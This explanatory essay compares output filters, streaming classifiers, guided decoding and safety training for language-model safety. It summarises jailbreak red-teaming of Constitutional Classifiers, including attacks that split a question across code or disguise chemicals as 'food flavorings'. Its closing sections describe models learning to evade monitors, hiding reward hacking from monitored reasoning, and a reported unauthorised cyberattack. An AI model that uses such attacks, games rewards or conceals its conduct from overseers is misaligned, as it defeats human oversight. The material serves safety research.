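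$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-Z)^{k-1}P(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z}.$$

Suppose a guided decoder has the exact value of every prefix, which is the probability that the classifier will pass the answer if the base model finishes it. As shown earlier, applying Bayes' rule at every token with these values rules out every rejected answer and divides the probability of every passing one by the initial value, $Z$. The decoder therefore also returns each passing answer $y$ with probability $P(y)/Z$.

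The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) describes the retrying procedure as rejection sampling, with valid JSON as an example. A JSON checker makes no errors, but the proof holds for any classifier, however inaccurate. If a classifier misclassifies a euphemistic sexual scene as harmless, the two systems return that scene equally often. Both would also miss harmful outputs that no efficient filter can recognise, like those in Ball and colleagues' theorem.

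A real decoder has only estimated values, so its outputs will differ from those of the filter. The decoder can also be stricter than the classifier's cut-off by favouring texts with very good scores, but a filter can be made stricter too by changing its cut-off.

### The errors they share

Say the base model writes 1,000 answers and 10% of them are unsafe. The classifier misses 5% of the unsafe answers and wrongly rejects 2% of the safe ones. It then passes 5 of the 100 unsafe answers and 882 of the 900 safe ones, so the unsafe share of what it passes is

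$$\frac{5}{5+882} \approx 0.56\%.$$

If every prompt has the same 10% risk, 0.56% of released answers are unsafe with either retries or perfect guidance. A filter that refuses instead of retrying would answer 0.5% of requests unsafely and refuse 11.3%.

Refusing is much safer than retrying when nearly all of the model's answers to a prompt are unsafe. If a jailbreak makes 99% of answers unsafe and the classifier's error rates stay the same, the classifier would pass about 50 unsafe answers and 10 safe ones out of 1,000. About 83% of the answers users receive would therefore be unsafe, whether the system retries until an answer passes or guides generation perfectly. A filter that refuses after one rejection would release an unsafe answer 5% of the time, and one that allows four attempts would do so 18% of the time.

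Limiting the number of attempts therefore improves safety as well as saving computation. A guided decoder could get similar protection by checking the value before it writes anything and refusing if the value is low. In this example, that initial value is 0.06, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary prompt.

### Attempts, waiting and usable answers

A filter with retries needs $1/Z$ attempts on average, which is 1.13 for the ordinary prompt above and about 17 for the jailbreak. If only one answer in a thousand passes, it needs a thousand. A perfect decoder would write a single answer in each case, but it would need the exact values, which are generally too hard to compute.

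A decoder can also reject and retry one token at a time, as Einbinder and colleagues do in value-filtered decoding. As with whole answers, the first token that passes is an exact sample from the base model's probabilities restricted to acceptable tokens. Rejecting a token wastes far less computation than rejecting a whole answer.

All masking distorts the model's output distribution. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) calls such decoding "both slow and greedy". Its sampler checks far fewer tokens, generates several texts in parallel, and computes weights that correct the distortion across them. The number of checks grows with the KL divergence between the constrained and unconstrained models, so a model that already mostly obeys the rule needs few checks.

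A filter that judges complete answers also makes users wait until the whole answer is generated. At 80 tokens per second, a 400-token answer takes five seconds, and every retry adds another five unless the attempts run in parallel. Checking smaller pieces shortens the wait. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) draws several candidate blocks of tokens, keeps the best and continues from there, so the user waits for only one block at a time. It needed as few as a tenth as many candidates to reach the same reward as choosing among complete answers. C-SafeGen's claim-by-claim rewriting saves time in the same way.

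A filter that only blocks leaves the user with no answer. A decoder can steer the model towards a harmless answer, such as a general explanation without the dangerous details. A filter with retries can also return a harmless answer if the model produces them often enough.

### Filters that run during generation

A streaming filter checks an answer while the model is still writing it. Like a decoding-time guide, it has to judge partial text, but it can only stop the answer, not change what the model writes next.

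Qwen3Guard comes in two versions, which show how much accuracy a filter loses by judging partial text. One classifies complete answers, and the other, Qwen3Guard-Stream, classifies the answer so far after each new token. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares them by F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe answers a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On English answers, the largest complete-answer model scored 83.9 and the largest streaming model scored 81.1.

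To train the streaming version, its developers needed to know where each unsafe answer became unsafe. They had several language models continue each prefix of the answer and looked for prefixes with at least 85% unsafe or controversial continuations. This test alone would flag harmless openings that often lead to such continuations, so another model also had to classify the prefix itself as unsafe. The developers marked the boundary at the first token where both conditions held.

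In 86% of the 813 unsafe or controversial answers tested, the filter raised its first alarm in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the problem. Answers that included the model's reasoning were harder to check because reasoning is long and informal. The filter caught the problem within 128 tokens in about 67% of these answers.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, April 2026) introduces StreamGuard, a filter that predicts how likely a partial answer is to become harmful. If an answer has announced instructions for building a bomb but not yet given any, a filter trained to detect where text becomes harmful may still label it safe. StreamGuard is trained to give it a high risk score if most continuations would be harmful. For each training prefix, four language models wrote four continuations each, Qwen3Guard scored them, and the average score became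 the training target. This target estimates one minus the value, although the continuations came from those four models rather than the model that the filter will protect. A decoder could use the same score to guide generation.

The table compares the largest versions of the two filters. An alarm counts as on time if it comes before the first unsafe sentence ends.

| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
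|---|---|---|
| On time | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Late | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Missed | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| False alarms on harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones | 4.6% | 4.5% |

The difference in misses is about 24 of the 813 answers. StreamGuard also learned from Qwen3Guard's verdicts, so it probably makes some of the same errors. When Kavumba and colleagues trained it on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, it flagged 95.1% of unsafe answers on time, but false alarms rose to 6.8%. *FreoStream* (2026) notes that a filter that reacts to what might come next can block a user even when the model would have given a safe and helpful answer.

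### Text that the user has already seen

If the software displays each token immediately, an alarm on the last word of an unsafe sentence can count as "on time" even though the user has already read most of the sentence. The software can remove the sentence from the screen, but the user may have read or copied it by then. A guided decoder that displays tokens immediately has the same problem when its guide detects a mistake too late.

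The remedy is to check each piece of text before releasing it. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, proves that this check can be exact for rules about patterns of characters, such as a rule that blocks any text containing both "color" and "shape" as whole words. The filter tracks how far each pattern has progressed instead of rereading the whole text, yet it withholds exactly the same piece as a filter that rereads everything. Frost found no disagreements between the two filters in about 202,000 test cases.

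Even here, the filter checks only the text so far. It blocks an answer that has just reached "shape", although the next letter might make it "shapes", which the rule allows. Frost also stresses that the result is not evidence of semantic safety.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to meaning. It holds back each sentence until a classifier has checked it, while the model writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, which is less time than the model needs to write a typical piece of ten tokens at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. The checks therefore add only 36 milliseconds to an average answer, compared with 576 if the model had to pause for each of its 16 pieces. The user also has to wait for the model to write the first sentence before seeing any text.

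Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences and raised a false alarm at some point in 7.41% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged about 70% and 9%. SentGuard's lead in catching unsafe answers within two sentences was smallest on XSTest (92% against 90%) and largest on Yu and colleagues' own test set (90% against 37%). SentGuard's training data came from the same collection as that test set, which probably explains part of the gap.

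The buffer guarantees that users see only text the classifier has passed. It doesn't protect users if the classifier passes an unsafe sentence and detects the danger only in the next one.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Of the filters described in public, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have been attacked the most thoroughly. They aim to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the "constitution" as a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes training examples for each topic, and software then translates, rephrases and disguises them.

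One classifier reads the user's prompt. Another reads the answer and predicts after every token whether the full answer will be harmful. FUDGE's classifier makes much the same prediction, but here the software stops the answer when the score is too high instead of changing the next token's probabilities.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The prototype protected individual questions less well, and more than 30 reports contained an answer at least that detailed to the easiest one.

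The attack also exposed a software error outside the classifier that let some participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The error at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%. However, human testers spent their 3,000 hours attacking the prototype and did not test the later version.

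*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Attackers had found that they could hide a question in pieces across a computer program, or have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Such answers look harmless to a classifier that can't see the prompt, so the new "exchange classifier" reads the prompt and answer together. Two attacks that split up the request and obscured the answer also made the model less useful to the attacker, cutting its accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

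The final system saves computing power by checking in two stages. A probe monitors every answer by reading the model's hidden states. When the probe's score is high, a separate language model also reads the exchange, and the software combines the two scores. In the table, which compares Anthropic's systems, a "serious" attack is one that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

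| System | Computing cost | Serious attacks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing power is large and clear, but the improvement in security between the first and last rows is less certain. At the first system's rate, we would expect about 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts. We would still see one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers, but they used automated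 tools and needed substantial effort.

The refusal rate for the final system comes from a month-long shadow deployment, ending on 1 January 2026, on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system ran alongside the live service so that developers could measure what it would do. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage.

### Hidden states and partial text

The probe is a filter that reads hidden states, so reading them is not an advantage unique to decoders. It requires access to the model's internals, which a provider has but an outside company usually lacks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate language model would take 8 billion. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked well because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate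 classifiers.

A probe has the disadvantage of working only with the model whose hidden states it learned to read, as Kavumba and colleagues point out. *PlugGuard* uses a probe because developers who need speed otherwise tend to choose small, less accurate filters. *NExT-Guard* instead reads the hidden states of a filter built for complete texts and finds that they already contain signals about the risk of individual tokens.

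Filters and decoders need different scores for partial text. Suppose a harmless opening leads to a harmful answer half the time. A decoder needs a score of 0.5 for that opening, because it chooses each next token by how the token changes the odds of harm. A streaming filter should usually let the opening through, since stopping there would also block the half of answers that end safely. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained their probe to give such openings a low risk score and to raise it only once the harm appears. So a good streaming filter may guide a decoder poorly, even if it recognises finished harmful answers very well.

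### Both methods on the same model

Published comparisons between filters and guided decoders are rare. Einbinder and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary decoding and other decoding-time methods. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) compares its own intervention during generation with filters such as Llama Guard 3. Those filters are separately trained models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of applying a classifier during generation rather than to the finished output.

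The clearest comparison dates from 2021, when Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tested both approaches on the same 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. Their filter drew up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first that a classifier scored as very unlikely to be toxic, or the best of the four if none qualified. The guided decoder, PPLM, uses a simple classifier to shift the model's hidden states towards less toxic text while keeping its predictions close to the original ones. The table shows how often at least one of 25 outputs was toxic according to Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier.

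| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| Filter | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| Both | 23% | 3% | 1% |

The filter did much better than PPLM, and combining the two did best on prompted text. But the two methods used different classifiers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of applying a classifier during decoding rather than afterwards. The filter used a full language model trained on labelled online comments, much like those used to train Perspective, which may have favoured it. PPLM's classifier was far simpler, and the researchers ran PPLM on a tenth as many prompts to save computing power.

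Welbl and colleagues also had people rate the outputs, and these ratings confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity. After strong interventions, though, the raters often disagreed with Perspective when it still gave an output a high toxicity score. The interventions also made the models worse at modelling texts about marginalised groups, partly because toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless texts that mention these groups. Retrying and guiding with a classifier that has this bias would both make such texts rarer.

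Ahmed and colleagues tested their look-ahead method by using the same classifier to guide decoding and to choose the best of several complete texts. Guided decoding left fewer toxic outputs than choosing among complete texts. This is compatible with the equivalence, because the choice was limited to a fixed number of texts and the decoder did not sample from the exact conditioned distribution. The same classifier also judged the results, so they don't show which method people would judge better.

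No published study appears to compare a filter with retries to a guided decoder using the same model, prompts, classifier and computing budget, with people judging the outputs. For future work, Cunningham and colleagues suggest feeding their classifiers' signals directly into sampling.

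## Direct comparisons with safety training

Safety training changes the model so that it is less likely to write a harmful response, while filters and guided decoders leave the base model unchanged. In the ideal case, though, fine-tuning and guided decoding produce the same outputs with the same probabilities.

### The shared optimum

Developers often fine-tune a model to score well with a reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the base model's probability of writing response $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward for that response. Training looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

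$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This is the trade-off that led to exponential reweighting earlier, now applied to whole responses, and the best distribution is

$$q^*(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *EXACT* (2026) includes a proof that there is no other optimum. Fine-tuning amounts to shrinking the KL divergence between the model and $q^*$, as *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) shows.

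A decoder can sample from $q^*$ without changing the base model. Let $S$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the base model might complete a prefix. The decoder picks token $v$ with probability

$$\pi(v \mid y_{<t})\,\frac{S(y_{<t}v)}{S(y_{<t})}.$$

Over a whole response, these ratios cancel, as they do under Bayes' rule, leaving $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. *PITA* (2025) proves the same result by working backwards from the last token.

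Suppose the base model answers a prompt safely 80% of the time, safe responses get a reward of 1 and unsafe ones 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weight of each safe response is then multiplied by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and after normalization the unsafe share falls from 20% to 3.3%. A perfectly fine-tuned model and a perfect decoder would both fail 3.3% of the time, so neither would guarantee safety. They would also reproduce every mistake in the reward model.

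### Errors, costs and changes of rule

Real systems only approximate this optimum. A decoder relies on a guide's estimates of $S$, and to save time it usually scores only the base model's highest-ranked tokens, as *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes. Fine-tuning avoids these calculations during generation, but it relies on a limited set of training prompts and may generalise badly to others.

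*Drift* (2025) describes methods that borrow from both approaches by fine-tuning only a small model and comparing it with its original version. If fine-tuning made a token twice as likely in the small model, the decoder doubles that token's weight in the large one. This matches the optimum only if the two base models would finish the text equally well, which is doubtful when one is much more capable.

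Training takes a lot of computation once, while guided decoding adds some to every request. *EnchTable* (2025) reports about five hours for one standard form of preference training, and two and a half for a version that trains only a small add-on. Suppose a training run takes as much computation as generating ten million responses. Best-of-20 sampling generates 19 extra responses per request, so it would use more computation than training after about 526,000 requests. A service that handles a billion requests a day would reach that number in under a minute.

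Decoding-time methods are more attractive than safety training when rules change often or differ between users. A provider can run one model with a strict setting for teenagers and a looser one for adults, and adjust either without changing the weights. Introducing a new definition of harm is harder because it may require training a new guide. *Safety Game* (2025) points out that selecting among finished responses also works when a developer can reach a model only through a provider's interface.

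The effects of safety training are in the model's weights, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the decoder. Developers can, however, train a model on a decoder's outputs. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) did this with 10% of the original data and came close to the results of training on the full dataset, though it measured general response quality rather than safety. *InfAlign* (2024) instead adjusts the training reward so that the model performs best with the decoding procedure it will use.

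### Setting the penalty from a calibration set

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, take the objective of an established training method, Safe RLHF, and apply it during decoding. Safe RLHF uses one model to score helpfulness, $r$, and another to score harm, $c$. It maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score within a budget. Their method, LARA, combines the two scores into

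$$r(y) - \lambda\,c(y).$$

If $\lambda$ is too small, the decoder exceeds the harm budget, and if it is too large, the decoder gives up helpfulness for nothing. LARA finds the right value as follows:

1. The base model writes 20 responses to each of 2,000 calibration prompts, and the two models score them.
2. For a trial value of $\lambda$, each response gets a weight of $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$, and the software computes the weighted average harm score.
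3. This average can only fall or stay the same as $\lambda$ rises, so a simple search finds the value at which it meets the budget.

Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely initially, and $\beta$ is 1. The most helpful response has a reward of 2 and a harm score of 3. The others have rewards of 1 and 0, and harm scores of −1 and −2, respectively. With no penalty, the weighted average harm score is about 1.6. With $\lambda = 0.35$, it is about zero, which would meet a budget of zero, but the model still gives the harmful response 31% of the time. LARA's guarantee concerns this average, so it permits harmful responses as long as harmless ones offset them.

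Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimated $\lambda$ will be close to the ideal one if the calibration set is large enough. Because the proof must cover the worst case, its conditions imply more than nine million responses per prompt, even if all scores lie between −1 and 1, the search stops at $\lambda = 1$, and $\beta$ is 1. The evidence that 20 are enough is therefore experimental. The table shows results for a Llama model with three billion parameters and best-of-20 sampling, with lower scores meaning less harm.

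| Harm budget | Penalty $\lambda$ | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No value works | – |

Chittepu and colleagues describe the guarantee as exact for methods that choose among whole responses, such as best-of-N. Strictly, the proof covers a sampler that draws responses in proportion to their weights, whereas best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring response. For methods that guide each token, they present the calibrated $\lambda$ only as a sensible setting, because those methods don't use exact values.

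They then compared LARA with fine-tuned versions of the same model on 1,024 test prompts. Best-of-20 came closer to the fine-tuned models than any other decoding-time method. When separate reward and cost models judged the responses, best-of-20 was more helpful than SafeDPO, a simpler training method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. The methods that guided each token were more harmless than the base model but less helpful. The best of these used a guide trained to predict the outcome of a partial text, and the weakest scored prefixes in cruder ways.

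When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, Safe RLHF still came first and best-of-20 was still comparable to SafeDPO, but best-of-20 scored about the same with the calibrated penalty as without it. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but the penalty may also have mostly improved the kind of harmlessness that cost models measure. Human ratings would help settle the question.

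LARA required training reward and cost models, but not fine-tuning the base model. Recalculating $\lambda$ 10,000 times on resampled calibration data took only about two minutes.

### Training first, then choosing

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, fine-tune a model and then also select among its responses. During training, they subtract a fixed penalty whenever the average harm score exceeds a limit $d$:

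$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max(\mathbb{E}[c] - d,\ 0).$$

They prove that the best solution exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R/\varepsilon$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. Like LARA's, this guarantee applies to an average, as they state. It also applies only to the best solution, which a real training run may not find.

Their best-of-N result applies to individual responses. The decoder scores each candidate by its reward minus $\lambda$ times its excess over the limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit and $\lambda$ is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. For example, with rewards between 0 and 10 and $\lambda = 30$, the excess is at most a third. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If they range from $-R$ to $R$, the same bound requires a $\lambda$ twice as large. A filter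 that discards every candidate above the limit uses the same classifier and guarantees no excess.

The guarantee does not hold when no candidate is within the limit, and prior training makes this less likely. If each candidate independently has a 20% chance of being within the limit, ten candidates all exceed it on 11% of prompts. If training raises that chance to 60%, they all exceed it on about one prompt in 10,000.

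A human expert judged the best-of-10 responses to 80 prompts. The model trained with the new method gave 76 safe responses (95%), and one trained with Safe RLHF gave 49 (61%). Since both models used best-of-10, this result compares the training methods and doesn't show how much selection added. In a separate test with one response per prompt, people judged 93.6% of the new method's responses safe and 64.0% of Safe RLHF's. These rates are close to the best-of-10 rates, so selection may have added little, although the prompts were different.

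The single-response test also separated the two changes that Pandit and colleagues made to Safe RLHF:

| Harm classifier | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Old | New | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Old | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | New | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Replacing only the classifier helped more than replacing only the objective. On 1,000 labelled examples, the old classifier rejected 422 of 466 safe responses, while the new one rejected 22. The old classifier gave a high harm score to a reply that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and refused to help with it. A decoder guided by that classifier would have steered away from this harmless reply.

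With a large penalty ($\lambda = 30$), every response fell within the limit according to the classifier, but helpfulness dropped sharply. With smaller penalties ($\lambda$ between 3 and 10), many responses to jailbreaks stayed above the limit.

Other evidence also suggests that decoding-time methods and safety training work well together. InferenceGuard kept more responses within its budget when the base model already had safety training. *EnchTable* tested two inference-time methods, SafeDecoding and an added safety instruction, on a fine-tuned coding model. Both made the model moderately safer but noticeably less useful. The paper suggests combining such methods with changes to the weights.

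### What training can do that a guide cannot

A safety-trained model can use everything it knows to judge a request. If a user mentions a maths test at school and later asks for a love scene, the model can infer that the user may be a minor. A guide can read the same conversation, but it might have to be about as capable as the model to interpret it equally well, and the decoder would have to run it throughout the response. The trained model's advantage shrinks if a small classifier supplies the training reward, because the model then learns that classifier's mistakes. The comparisons above don't measure this advantage separately.

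Training also takes effect before any text is generated, so a trained model can plan a safe response from the start. A decoder that intervenes halfway has to continue safely from text that the model began as a different response, as when the offer to help a jewel thief turned into advice on appraising jewellery.

The opening of a response matters a great deal for safety. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) compares ordinary preference training with a version that focuses on the beginnings of responses. On 500 harmful requests, the new version raised the share of safe responses from 45.2% to 82.1% for a Mistral model and from 78.3% to 87.3% for a Llama model. But the improved Mistral model still responded unsafely to about 90 of the 500 requests.

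### Why training alone is not enough

Those remaining failures illustrate that training can't guarantee the safety of any single output. An ordinary model gives every token a probability above zero, so training can make a forbidden response extremely unlikely but can't rule it out. Masking tokens during decoding can rule it out if someone can write a rule that defines what is forbidden.

Later fine-tuning can also undo safety training. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned models on a few harmful examples, and the models then complied with nearly all harmful requests in one benchmark. Several studies cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) report that harmless data can weaken safety too. One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, and another is that it depends on a small share of the model's weights. Under either explanation, a customer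 who fine-tunes a model only to make it a better coding assistant could damage the safeguards by accident.

Developers can try to restore the safety a model loses in fine-tuning. *EnchTable*'s method does this in under seven minutes, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a patch for open models that needs no further training. In a hosted service, a decoder whose guide reads only text stays in place after fine-tuning, and the guide scores a given text as it did before. The provider still has to recalibrate any threshold, because the fine-tuned model writes different text.

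If training punishes only the violations that a monitor detects, more training can make a model less safe. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives of an agent that is rewarded for completing tasks. Suppose it earns 10 points by breaking a rule and 4 by respecting it, and loses 20 if the monitor catches the violation. Breaking the rule earns more on average whenever the monitor catches fewer than 30% of violations, so training can teach the agent to avoid detection. Baum offers this as an explanation for the "Hugging Face incident", in which a model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack against safety instructions that it appeared to understand.

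Guided decoding can also favour violations that its classifier misses, as the experiments with best-of-N sampling showed. Unlike safety training, it leaves the weights unchanged, so the base model doesn't learn from one response how to evade the classifier in the next.

### Suppressed words and unchanged conduct

Training can change what a model writes about its conduct without improving the conduct, as an accident at Google shows. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes some tests might just put the expected answers in the code. In one training run, the system that penalised such shortcuts could also see the model's written reasoning, so training pushed the model not to mention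 the shortcuts there.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning, fell by 61% during training. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

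The 61% figure is based on a count of words, not shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, 100 shortcuts would have become 126. The silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46, and the openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the decline. But hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other possible causes of uninformative reasoning, including that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer.

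The finding concerns training and doesn't measure what a decoder would do. A decoder that masked the word "hack" would not train the model. It might prevent some shortcuts, since the model's later text depends on its earlier text, or the model might take the same shortcut and describe it in other words. Google's experiment doesn't show which would happen, but it does give a reason not to treat a drop in forbidden words as proof of better behavior, whichever method caused the drop.

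How much this matters depends on the property. A decoder that blocks explicit sexual text prevents a violation of a policy against such text, because the text is itself the violation. If a policy forbids cheating on a programming task, however, the model's written reasoning is only evidence of cheating, and a decoder that suppresses it may leave the cheating in place and make it harder to detect.
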